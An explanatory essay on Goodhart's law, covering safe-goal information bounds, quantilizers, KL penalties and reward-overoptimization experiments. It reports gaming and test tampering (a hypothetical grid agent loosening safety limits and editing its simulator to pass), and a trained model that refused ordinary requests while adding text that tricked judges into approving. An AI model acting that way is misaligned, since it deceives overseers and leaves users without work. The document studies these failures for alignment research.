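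In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a major blackout grows. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get even one accepted.

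### How many bits a safe goal needs

Theorem 1 gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a perfect maximizer of that proxy is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

D = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

Here b is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one with probability b. It measures how different their probability distributions are. D is large when T is well above b, meaning that an arbitrary goal does far worse than the designer will accept. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so making b a thousand times smaller adds only a few bits.

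The other factor depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The p in the formula is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need to list a safe outcome and others to fall back on. The list is roughly 1/p outcomes long.

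In a simplified version of the paper's toy case, outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and one outcome in a thousand is safe. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. For that choice to be safe half the time, the proxy's top-ranked outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. Raising the chance from one in a thousand to one in two takes about 4 bits of information per group. Information the designer gives about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

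The general formula gives the same answer for T = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million. The table shows how the bound changes with other inputs when T stays at 0.5.

| b | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

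Half a megabyte, or 4 million bits, is about the size of a plain-text novel. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so conveying that much information would take at least 4 million comparisons. At a hundred an hour, that is 40,000 hours, or about twenty years' work for one person. This is expensive, but a large company could afford it.

Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they assume much larger numbers. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes. But D depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, which can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long its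 description. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, as in the last row of the table, and such rarity is already a strong form of fragility. The theorem converts an assumption about how rare acceptable outcomes are into an amount of information, so it cannot be independent evidence for that assumption.

The theorem gives only a minimum, so the small numbers do not show that a safe goal is easy to specify. Half a megabyte of the wrong information would be useless. Surprisingly, the minimum can fall as an agent becomes able to bring about more outcomes. If it could bring about any outcome, p would be 1 and the minimum would be 4 bits. The million-fold multiplier comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes will be attainable.

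### The theorem's assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is safe doesn't help predict whether another is, even if the two differ by only one line in a log file. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Their Theorem 2 allows outcomes to fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

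They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. If that holds without exception in an environment with no randomness, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the multiplier stays in the millions. Suppose instead that a group contains ten million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million independently of the rest. At least one will then be attainable about 99.995% of the time, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the minimum is again about 4 bits. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" contains an enormous number of log files, and a competent agent could nearly always produce one of them. How much information a safe goal needs therefore depends mostly on how far people's judgements generalize, a question the paper leaves largely to future work.

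The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover systems that keep learning people's preferences while they operate.

The agent must also maximize the proxy exactly. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system whose settings no longer change. Such a system does not explicitly optimize anything, though some researchers worry it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues say future work should establish when such frozen systems are safe.

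### Some optimization is better than none

Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) concerns an agent that optimizes less than fully. The agent starts with the best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and shifts probability toward those with high expected proxy reward. A parameter λ sets how strongly it does this. The agent ignores the proxy when λ is zero and approaches a full maximizer as λ grows. The theorem states that for any limit on the proxy's bits, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than V₀. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

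At very low pressure, the gain is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies, so a crude proxy helps if it tends to be higher when the true reward is higher. The theorem guarantees only that a helpful proxy exists, so a badly chosen one can still do harm even at very low pressure. It also doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right pressure.

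The same kind of shift can abruptly turn a gain into a loss. Suppose half of an assistant's ordinary actions are useless, with a true value and a proxy score of 0. Almost all the others are helpful, with a true value and a proxy score of 1. One in a million is ruinous, with a true value of −100 and a proxy score of 10. The assistant multiplies each action's ordinary probability by e raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average true value is 0.50 when λ is 0. It peaks at 0.62 when λ is 0.6, then falls to −0.45 when λ is 1 and −99 when λ is 2. The assistant takes the ruinous action about once in 3,500 times when λ is 0.6, and 99% of the time when λ is 2.

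A developer who can observe only the proxy score would not know where to stop, and the best setting depends on how rare the ruinous action is and how highly the proxy scores it. The developer might therefore prefer a limit that works without this knowledge.

### Quantilizers

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour such a limit should produce. An AI asked to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop, rather than keep working to make success very slightly more likely. As with the widget-maker that had a target of 15, a goal with a ceiling does not guarantee this behaviour, because a 0.9999 chance of a pink car still scores higher than a 0.999 chance.

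An agent could instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This rule allows mild plans but doesn't require them, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. A plan to build a second AI that maximizes without restraint might qualify too.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to deal with this problem. It starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says the expected harm is at most 100 times that of acting from the base distribution if q is 1%, and at most 10 times if q is 10%. This is because no action becomes more than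 1/q times as likely as before. If actions from the base distribution cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 1% will cause it at most once in 10,000 times.

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful or how highly the proxy rates them. For the assistant with the one-in-a-million ruinous action, a 1% quantilizer earns an average of 0.99, compared with at most 0.62 for any value of λ.

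The bound also gives a rough estimate of how strong optimization must be before a rare harm becomes likely. Selecting the top 1% of actions takes about 6.6 bits of optimization. Each further bit can at most double the probability of any given harm, so a harm that occurs once in a million ordinary actions needs about 20 bits before it can become near certain, however highly a flawed goal ranks it. This holds only if the selector respects the base distribution and the base distribution is safe.

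Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, identifies another condition for Taylor's guarantee. He divides true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an unwritten part that human demonstrations are supposed to convey. The guarantee holds if the unwritten part has an upper limit. Without a limit, ordinary behaviour might be acceptable on average only because a few actions have huge unwritten benefits that offset common harms, and a quantilizer could lose those benefits while keeping the harms.

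Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and under the ordinary optimizer it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimizer on all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only one where the theory offered a guarantee.

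Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If an agent picks from the top 1% separately at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent could choose whole plans instead of single steps, but it would then need a good base distribution over plans.

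The limit on harm also limits benefit. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a 1% quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in ten million times. Arbital gives this as a reason to think that quantilizing isn't quite what people want. It still counts the idea as progress because a quantilizer would seldom turn itself into a maximizer, since building an unrestrained optimizer is bizarre by ordinary standards. This protection would weaken if people routinely delegated work to powerful AI agents, because a base distribution learned from their behaviour would then give delegation a higher probability.

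### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models often use a related limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a base model and fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers. They then train the language model to earn high reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the base model. Unlike a quantilizer's rule, this penalty does not cap how much more likely a single answer can become, because a large increase adds little to the penalty if the answer remains rare.

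Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the base model's answers score above any large number t with probability 1/t³. Training could raise the share of answers above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would increase the average score by at least 10 at a divergence of 0.22 bits. Producing answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 would give the same gain at a divergence of 0.0004 bits. If the tail instead shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the gain requires a divergence of about 14 bits at either threshold.

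If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model and the true value of answers has a light tail, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying so close to the base model that its answers are no better on average than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the outcome is no worse than not optimizing at all. They also note that other kinds of policy can score highly, so whether training produces one of these depends on the details of the training.

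Changing the limit does not avoid the problem. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only answers above an ever higher score also brings no improvement in the end. A quantilizer that selects an ever smaller top fraction works in essentially this way. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, however, optimizing harder keeps improving the answers.

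Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for mediocre answers and exact for all others. Extreme scores then come only from mediocre answers with errors that happen to raise their scores, and the benefit of selection vanishes even though the errors have light tails.

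Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without the independence assumption that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had made. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected value of the goal at a high proxy score m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the goal varies more than the error, this is always positive, so pushing the proxy up also pushes the goal up. Outside that condition it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, a proxy score of 20 goes with a goal value of about −5. Light tails therefore do not make a proxy safe if its errors are large and tend to be highest where the goal is lowest.

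In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. Optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than the catastrophic Goodhart result. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so tail thickness alone does not determine the damage.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. The results for random strings of text were less clear. The researchers also ran an automated search for text with unusually high rewards. If the chat model gave the best text from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 19 bits.

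This is mildly reassuring for those two models. But the tests measured the reward and not its error, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many for any search to cover. Both models are also small and date from before 2025. Other experiments have found that optimizing reward models too hard makes answers worse, which independent light-tailed errors would not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are linked. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of this kind of training.

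The base model can itself be a source of danger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base model trained to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't predict exactly what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An optimizer can exploit this and still stay close to the imitator. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, even a 1% quantilizer may take it 10% of the time. The paper finds that a fairly tight KL limit is necessary to stop an agent from reaching nearly the maximum reward, and that this limit can loosen only extremely slowly as training data increases.

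### Would competition remove the limits?

All these limits have drawbacks. MIRI acknowledges that an agent that settles for good strategies gives up some of the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks, and Marklund and colleagues say much the same about constraining capabilities. If companies and governments compete on results, those that loosen the limits may outperform the rest, who will then feel pressure to do the same. Carlsmith raises the more general puzzle of how a less optimized future could be desirable at all, since anyone sure of their goal would consider it worse.

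One reply is that developers have their own reasons to keep some limits on optimization, because optimizing a flawed proxy too hard makes a product worse. They already use KL penalties and early stopping to prevent this. The argument holds when developers notice the damage and are harmed by it themselves. It is weaker when the proxy keeps improving while something nobody measures gets worse, or when other people suffer the consequences, as in a blackout caused by software that passed every test.

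Another reply is that extra optimization often brings little benefit. If the quality of ordinary plans is normally distributed, plans in the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the mean, and those in the top 0.01% are 4.0 better. Selecting a hundred times more strictly increases this advantage by about half, but makes the bound on expected harm a hundred times higher. A competitor would gain little by taking that risk. But this argument depends on the distribution having thin tails. In financial trading, a few results can be worth more than all the rest combined, so a company that searches harder could gain a great deal. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward in such a setting also removes the agent's reason to avoid huge losses.

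Another approach is to change what an AI wants instead of how hard it searches. In a discussion of risk-averse AIs published by Forethought, a research organisation, one of the proposal's authors suggests giving AIs diminishing marginal utility, so that each additional gain matters less to them than the last. Such an AI could still maximize its expected utility, so its developer would not need to weaken its search. The same author calls training a quantilizer an open problem. But diminishing returns might not stop an AI from using a lot of resources to become more certain, as the widget-maker did. The proposal also discusses whether AIs might reason their way out of risk aversion.

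Where private incentives are too weak, developers would have to agree on limits. An agreement to select no more strictly than the top 1% of actions would have little effect unless everyone also agreed on the base distribution, because a developer could follow the rule while using a base that already favoured extreme actions.

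## What have experiments found when an imperfect goal is pushed harder?

To test how optimization strength affects outcomes, researchers give a system a flawed goal, called the proxy, increase the optimization pressure in steps, and score each step on both the proxy and the true objective. The true objective is harder to score because no one can compute what people want, so most of these experiments use a stand-in for it.

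### The first scaling curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced an experimental design that much later work has copied, though its language models, from the GPT-3 family of 2020, are now dated. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined which answers were good. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

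They applied pressure by two methods. Reinforcement learning alters the language model itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The number n is a dial for search strength, and each setting corresponds to a KL divergence from the base model:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, the same divergence as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 in 368 answers. Because of the logarithm, divergence grows slowly with n, and even 60,000 answers per prompt give only 10 nats. Best-of-n also shares the quantilizer's safeguard, because no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in the base model.

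Even a small fault in the proxy can make a high setting harmful. Suppose the proxy ranks answers perfectly, except that the 1 in 1,000 it ranks highest are worthless. Any other answer's true score is the fraction of answers it is better than, so an answer better than 70% of the others scores 0.7.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
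| 100 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.00 |

At n = 31, only 3% of the chosen answers are worthless, but at n = 1,000 the share is 63%.

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the gold score. They fitted one formula to each method, writing d for the square root of the divergence and R for the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

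The constant α governs the early gain and β the later loss. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the gain would disappear at about 24 nats, or roughly 50 billion answers per prompt. In the second formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

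Larger proxy models had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score declined later and more gently. More training data also raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

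Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise alone would not have lowered the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

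### Sudden drops

The other early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), tested nine flawed proxies written by the researchers for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. It did not rely on a learned gold model. The researchers varied the agent's capability mainly by changing the size of its neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

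For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose, and for four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a motorway among human drivers. People want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but average commuting time also rose because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

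In this task the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, but in most of the tasks tested they remained positively correlated even when optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. A developer who checked the correlation would therefore have had little warning.

The effect of using larger networks depended on the type of error in the proxy. True reward fell as networks grew for only one of the four proxies that included the right considerations with the wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or monitored only part of the road. This fits the earlier calculation, in which moderately wrong weights did little harm. However, one misweighted proxy that had seemed harmless, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

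The researchers chose which mistakes to test, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real mistakes do harm. Their definition of the true objective is also disputable in one case, the insulin task. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, and the result counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient.

### Stricter selection among answers

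Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that the average true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n rises. The score can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but it happens in only one of these four cases.

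The theorem's conditions also seem too weak to guarantee its result. Suppose the bottom 90% of answers by proxy score have a true score of 1. The answers above them have a true score of 0, except that those between the top 1 in 10,000 and the top 1 in 100 million have a true score of 1. Under best-of-n, the average true score is 0.90 at n = 1, 0.01 at n = 100, 0.99 at n = 1 million and almost 0 at n = 10 billion, so it changes direction twice. The result holds for best-of-n if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that assumption, a developer who sees the true score recover cannot conclude that it will keep improving.

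Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds how hard to optimize an imperfect goal for the best results. It needs a set of answers with known true scores, so it helps most where developers can already measure what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model the true scores of answers are independent and normally distributed, and the gain over the base model is at most

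σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores, K the divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises it by only 38%.

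The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth. The law describes only the height of the peak, and a developer has to stop near the peak to benefit from it.

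### Long training runs

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n, and recent experiments have run it for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and smaller models trained on its scores supplied the reward. When these smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum of 9 from them, while their gold-judge scores rose and then fell severely. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

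Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found smaller losses in creative writing. Their models repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the preferred story more likely. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit readers' votes served as the gold standard and gave the story-writing models Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a single number.

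Over about 460 training steps, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end when their judges answered directly, and 130 when their judges reasoned first. With those gaps, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. In a separate comparison, one run fell from 803 to 501, a gap at which the earlier policy would win 85% of the time.

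In the same study, more pressure sometimes helped. Making the penalty for moving away from the original model 50 times weaker raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The gold rating was still improving at the weakest penalty tested, so the best penalty may be weaker still.

Experiments on mathematics and reasoning have a firmer standard, because an answer is either correct or not. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy on unseen problems improved at first, then collapsed just as the reward jumped, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a model's evaluation of its own solutions as the reward and continued training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy then dropped sharply while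 the reward kept rising.

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can fail when that answer is wrong. If a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, pushing it towards the majority takes the first to 100% and the second to 0%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers stops a model from settling on its initial majority if the training algorithm adds the bonus before rescaling the rewards, but not after. The same proxy can therefore lead to different outcomes depending on a detail of the optimizer.

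### Improving the reward model

Larger reward models usually help. Raychev and colleagues got their best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues also found higher peaks and later declines with larger non-reasoning judges, but the decline was eventually severe at every size they tried, up to 14 billion parameters. Giving a judge written scoring criteria from the gold model improved its agreement with that model on a fixed set of answers but did not prevent the decline.

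A judge that agrees more often with the gold model on a fixed test can still train worse writers. Raychev and colleagues compared versions of one judge saved at different points in its training. The version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained better writers than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Optimization changes which answers the judge sees, and a test on ordinary answers does not measure how it handles the new ones.

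Combining several reward models makes it harder to exploit the errors of any one of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimization. Ensembles do not eliminate the problem, according to the title of one of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023. Models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, and averaging their scores does not remove a mistake they all make.

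Developers can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization diminished over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. Under their simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so going from three rounds to nine adds only as much as going from one to three.

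A small amount of reliable information may do more than a better judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This remedy is available only when someone knows the correct answers, as in mathematics.

### When the gold judge is wrong

An experiment can also fail to detect the harm if optimization exploits errors in the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps and then quickly. They read 100 answers from one of the trained models and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal.

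The trick worked on judges that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares the answers, the model beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons. The model had 8 billion parameters, while the gold judge it had fooled had 120 billion. Changing the gold judge's instructions did not stop the trick from working. A graph of the gold score alone would have shown steady progress. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the measure, which their own models were too weak to do.

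A gold model can also omit something that the proxy omits. In one of Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version opened with the same line. Most readers would penalize this repetition enough to prevent it, but neither the proxy nor the gold model did. The result is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's boredom example.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a model's apparent improvement can depend on the standard used to judge it. The experimenters trained a model on medical questions, scoring its answers against a list of criteria, then had three leading AI models compare it with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. If the judgments made without the criteria are closer to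 what people want, training made the model worse, even though strong judges were applying the criteria.

Other researchers have tried to make the standard more reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a gold judge from a different model family than the training judge, but still does not treat it as ground truth. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge so that they can identify when a model begins to exploit them. This makes the experiment less realistic, since an artificial bias may be easier or harder to exploit than one that nobody has noticed.

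### From the curves to the fragility thesis

These experiments support one half of the thesis well. The divergence described by extremal Goodhart occurs in trained neural networks as well as in mathematical models. A rise followed by a fall appears with different training methods, model sizes and tasks. Goldilocks' Law also predicts the early rise. But the fall does not always happen, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop as networks grew.

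The other half of the thesis is that the result is worth almost nothing. Most of the curves can't show whether this is true, because their scales have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score from a reward model would leave its preferences unchanged, and the same is true of Elo ratings. A fall of 130 points shows that one version usually beats another, but not what fraction of the value was lost. Accuracy does have a zero, so the collapses in self-training are the closest these experiments come to a total loss. Even then, the developers lose only a model's ability to solve problems, and they can go back to an earlier version.

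Many of the measured losses are modest, partly because of how the experiments work. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million answer to at most one in a thousand, so such an answer would barely affect the average unless it was extremely bad. A bad story or a wrong solution also harms nobody in the laboratory. If strong optimization is dangerous because of heavy-tailed errors or rare disasters, a few thousand ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal the danger.

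Nearly all of these studies vary search strength but keep reach small and fixed, which is their main limitation. The language models can only write text for a judge, however long they train. Pan and colleagues came closer to varying reach when they gave the traffic agent more precise control, but it still controlled the same cars. Almost none of the effects are permanent, because each story or simulated journey starts afresh.

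### How to test reach and permanence

An experiment on reach would keep the flawed goal and the quality of the search the same, and vary only what the agent can affect. In the traffic simulation, for example, the agent might control one car, then every car on the ramp, then the traffic lights of a whole city. The earlier example with a proxy x and a true goal x − x³/1,000 shows what could happen. An agent that searches perfectly always picks the largest x available, so it achieves a true value of 9 if x can go up to 10, and −24 if x can go up to 40.

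Experimenters would need to take care to hold search quality constant, because a wider range of actions is harder to search. An agent with more actions available might do less damage only because it failed to find the outcome that scores highest on the proxy. The experimenters could correct for this by sampling the available plans and checking that the agent's choice always ranks in the same top fraction by proxy score.

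To study permanence, experiments would vary how long the agent acts before someone can replace its goal, and how much of the damage the replacement can undo. The experiment with repeated retraining is the closest existing example, but it corrected only the reward model and the policy, and it included no outside world to repair.

Both experiments would need a true objective that the simulator can calculate, with a meaningful zero and several goods that cannot fully replace one another. Without a meaningful zero, a large loss could again be an artefact of the scale, and if one good could fully replace another, a small loss could reflect an assumption that speed makes up for people never getting home. Incidents outside the laboratory have wider reach and more lasting effects, but nobody holds the other factors constant.

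## Do trained AI systems make the kind of error that ruins the outcome?

Developers train AI systems on large numbers of examples rather than writing out a list of everything people value, and the trained systems may make different mistakes from a person writing such a list. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, raised this challenge to the fragility thesis in 2019 and developed it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepts that value may not survive if one of its components drops to zero, as boredom does in Yudkowsky's example. But she thinks this implies little about smaller errors, the kind she expects from a system that has learned from a lot of data.

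### Faces without noses

Grace compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning faces are fragile too. A child who draws a face from memory may well forget the nose, and someone who writes down human values from memory could likewise leave out something essential. An image model trained on photographs almost never omits the nose. Nearly all the portraits Grace saw on a website of computer-generated faces looked normal, though she once got one made of neon green goo. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the actual plan in 2009, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after the technology changed.

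She calls the distance between an AI's learned values and human values d, and argues that d can be above zero without disaster, though nobody knows how far above. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. There is therefore a region of acceptable values, and if an AI's values fell inside it, the future would be no worse on average than one shaped by the values of other people. Within a larger region, incentives can keep an agent's behavior acceptable, much as fear of punishment restrains cruel people, although she thinks this region is smaller for more capable agents.

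Grace also says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would survive extensive training and still be catastrophic. She considers three hypothetical AIs. The first has a slightly different concept of justice, and the second values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. The third infers from how rarely people act that they want everything to stay as it is, and crushes any attempt at improvement.

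The earlier budget example suggests that a goal with nearly perfect weights could also ruin the outcome if it fails to represent diminishing returns. A system trained on human choices probably wouldn't miss diminishing returns entirely, because people show them in everyday choices, such as when they stop eating because they are full. But it might learn them only for the quantities people have experienced. Nobody has chosen between a thousand years and a million years of the same pleasure, so the training data would contain no direct evidence of how fast the value of each additional year falls over that range.

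### The most face-like face

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, said the face analogy won't persuade him until the supposedly maximally face-like image looks human, according to a colleague. He thinks a typical generated face is the wrong test because a powerful agent looks for the option that scores highest.

The difference is easiest to see in a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image model in which a generator produces images and a discriminator classifies them as real or fake. A generator trained on faces normally produces ordinary faces. Soares's test would instead search all possible images for the one that the discriminator rates highest. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange fine-grained patterns. An agent with a learned goal might adjust the world in the same way to score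 as high as possible on that goal.

Defenders of Grace's analogy reply that image generators draw samples from a learned distribution rather than maximizing a judge's score, and that their designers do not need a judge that is reliable on every possible image. One defender fed a well-known face generator the most probable setting of its random inputs, and it produced a normal face. Searching for the image the judge scores highest might well produce something horrifying, but people rarely use the model that way.

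An AI that only sampled from the plans people might make would share this advantage, but its plans would seldom be better than human ones. Developers who want better results add search or reinforcement learning, which brings back the optimization pressure that worries Soares. In planning systems built on diffusion models, the successors to adversarial networks, giving more weight to the part that scores plans reportedly yields plans that score higher but are less realistic. In the language-model experiments described earlier, models optimized against learned judges also often found answers that the judges overrated. These results partly answer Soares's test for weak optimization, and so far the answer supports his view more than the portraits suggest.

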